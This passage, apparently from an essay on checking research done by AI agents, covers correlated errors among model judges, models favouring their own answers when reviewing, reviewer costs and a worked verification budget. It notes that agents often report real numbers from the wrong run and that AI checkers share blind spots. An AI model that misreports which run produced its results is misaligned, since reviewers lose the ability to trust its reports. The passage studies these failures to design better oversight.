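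Now suppose all five share a blind spot that covers 20% of errors. Each still misses 40% overall, so it must miss a quarter of the remaining 80% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40). The share that gets past n checks is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25^n:

| Number of checks | Errors missed if the checks are independent | Errors missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21.3% |
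| 5 | 1.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20.0% |

When checks share a blind spot, the third catches less than 4% of the original errors, and the tenth catches almost none. A decision about whether another check is worth its cost should therefore use the chance that it catches an error the earlier checks missed.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much language models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is:

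k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.391). All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

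These judges are old models, and their task was very different from auditing research. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable minority opinions. But newer models' errors won't necessarily be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they were more accurate or came from the same developer.

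A model rerun in a fresh context no longer sees its first answer, but it keeps the same tendencies. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judging wrong answers to questions about medical images were more likely to accept their own than those of other models, even though they weren't told which model had written each answer.

A single separate reviewer can still be well worth paying for. Gao and Xiao had agents list and run the defensible alternative analyses for ten published papers, at a total cost of $553. The reviewing agents found five faults serious enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. One agent had labeled an invalid procedure a randomization test, and the reviewer caught the error before any human looked at the work.

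### What stays scarce

Agents reduce the cost of some parts of each safeguard much more than others:

| Safeguard | What agents make cheap | What stays scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reanalysis | New code and hundreds of alternative analyses | Judgment about which alternatives are reasonable |
| Blind analysis | A fresh agent that hasn't seen the result | Someone outside the project to keep the secret |
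| Preregistration and analysis plans | A detailed plan and a full log of every pilot | Data that the agent hasn't seen |
| Red teams and staged review | Many written reviews | Reviewers with different blind spots, and people who can decide which faults matter |
| Adversarial collaboration | Simulations of what each theory predicts | A decisive experiment and a neutral arbiter |
| Sealed test set | Scoring | Unused test items and someone to hold them |

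The 150-agent study of the stock market cost only $1,558, and JFC needs about ten hours for a physics analysis, but both used data that other people had collected, so neither figure includes that work. Large training runs also stay expensive even when agent labor is cheap. If one run costs $50,000 in computing, repeating it with a second random seed costs another $50,000.

Keeping full logs takes little effort, but reading them can take a lot. *Beyond fabrication* found that agents often report a real number from the wrong run. A program that only checks whether the number appears somewhere in the agent's files accepts 87% to 95% of these errors. A better program looks for the run that produced each number. It could certify 23% of the claims, and human judges agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications they examined. The remaining claims may be true or false, so a person still has to check the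 important ones.

### Human review in 2026

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. The study measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. After ten months, the company had nearly reached its target, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated reviews covered more of the code than human reviews did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment.

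The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. Perhaps the extra human comments had never been worth much, or perhaps automated tests and reviews replaced them. The flat rate is weaker evidence about errors that nobody noticed. It is also a poor guide to research, because a faulty program often fails in use, while a false finding can stay in the literature for years.

Journals face a similar problem. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million. In one large submission system, review invitations more than doubled over eight years, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. That works out to about the same number of reviews. The acceptance rate began falling before research agents existed, so AI can't be the only cause.

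Achim also presents a mathematical model in which cheaper research can reduce the amount of verified knowledge. Editors can't see directly how good a researcher is, so they judge partly by how ambitious the work is. Ambition is informative while ambitious work is hard to produce. Once weaker researchers can easily imitate it, editors spend more of their reviewers' time on poor papers, and reviewers volunteer less often because they expect to learn less. Cheaper research wouldn't cause this harm if editors could observe researchers' quality directly. The model doesn't show whether science has reached this point.

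*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) defines verification pressure as the number of claims, times the effort needed to check each one, divided by the capacity for checking. If a laboratory produces 10 claims a week, each takes four hours to check, and its reviewers have 20 hours a week, the pressure is 10 × 4 / 20 = 2, so they can check half the claims. If agents raise output to 30 claims a week, the pressure rises to 6 and the reviewers can check only a sixth.

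Some forecasts of this gap are hard to take seriously. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) extrapolates from the length of tasks that agents can complete to suggest that the gap could grow 250-fold to 30,000-fold within five years. An agent that can complete longer tasks doesn't necessarily produce that many more claims.

Filtering can save reviewers some time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie and Ye, 2026) describes a system that rejects as many wrong solutions as possible while rarely rejecting a correct one. On difficult benchmark problems, it left people with 46% fewer wrong solutions to review than letting models vote did. Researchers who skip such filtering leave the work to their reviewers, which *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) compares to passing on a debt.

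### A budget for one agent project

*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) recommends that projects make verification a separate budget item, like computing and staff. To divide that budget, researchers can use the questions Gamble and colleagues propose for clinical trials: how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, and whether anyone would notice it.

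Suppose an agent studies whether a tutoring programme improves school results. It produces 200 exploratory results and writes a paper with ten supporting claims and one main claim, that the programme works. A school district will spend $300,000 on the programme if the main claim holds up. Human time costs $50 an hour. An agent reruns existing code for $1.67, the price in *PaperRepro* (2026), and writes new code for $7.54. Listing and running the alternative analyses costs $56, the median in Gao and Xiao.

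| Claims | Checks | Agents | People | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 exploratory results | One rerun each; a person samples a few | $334 | 2 hours, $100 | None |
| 10 supporting claims | Two new implementations each, by models from different developers; a person examines the differences | $151 | 10 hours, $500 | None |
| 1 main claim | Two new implementations and all reasonable alternatives; an expert reviews the design; a test on unseen data | $71 | 20 hours, $1,000 | $5,600 |
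| Total | | $556 | $1,600 | $5,600 |

Agents do most of the checking but account for 7% of the $7,756 total cost. Their share might be smaller in practice, because the prices are for whole papers rather than single claims. It could also be larger, because checking can involve costs beyond language models. *FactReview* (2026), a system that runs a paper's experiments to check its claims, costs $14.40 in total, of which $3.20 is for language models.

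The reruns are worthwhile even for exploratory results. Brodeur et al. could reproduce 85% of published results from the original data and code. If the agent's results failed to reproduce at the same 15% rate, a $1.67 rerun would pay for itself whenever a bad result would waste more than $11, or about 13 minutes of someone's time.

Checking a supporting claim with two implementations and an hour of human time costs about $65. Given the earlier 10% chance of an error and 70% chance of catching it, the check is worthwhile if the error would cost more than about $930. Buying new data for each supporting claim would make sense only if the errors were far more expensive.

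The main claim is different because the agent chose it after seeing 200 results. If there is a 50% chance that it is false, new data with a 5% false-positive rate would expose it 95% of the time, avoiding an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.95 × $300,000 = $142,500. With 80% power, the test also has a 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% chance of rejecting a programme that works. If that mistake also costs $300,000, the expected benefit falls by $30,000 to $112,500, which is still about 20 times the price of the data.

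The project should also keep some human hours in reserve. About half of the teams that Brodeur et al. studied spent 5 to 20 days on a reanalysis, but about 8% spent more than 100, usually because they had found major errors and had to discuss them repeatedly with the original authors.
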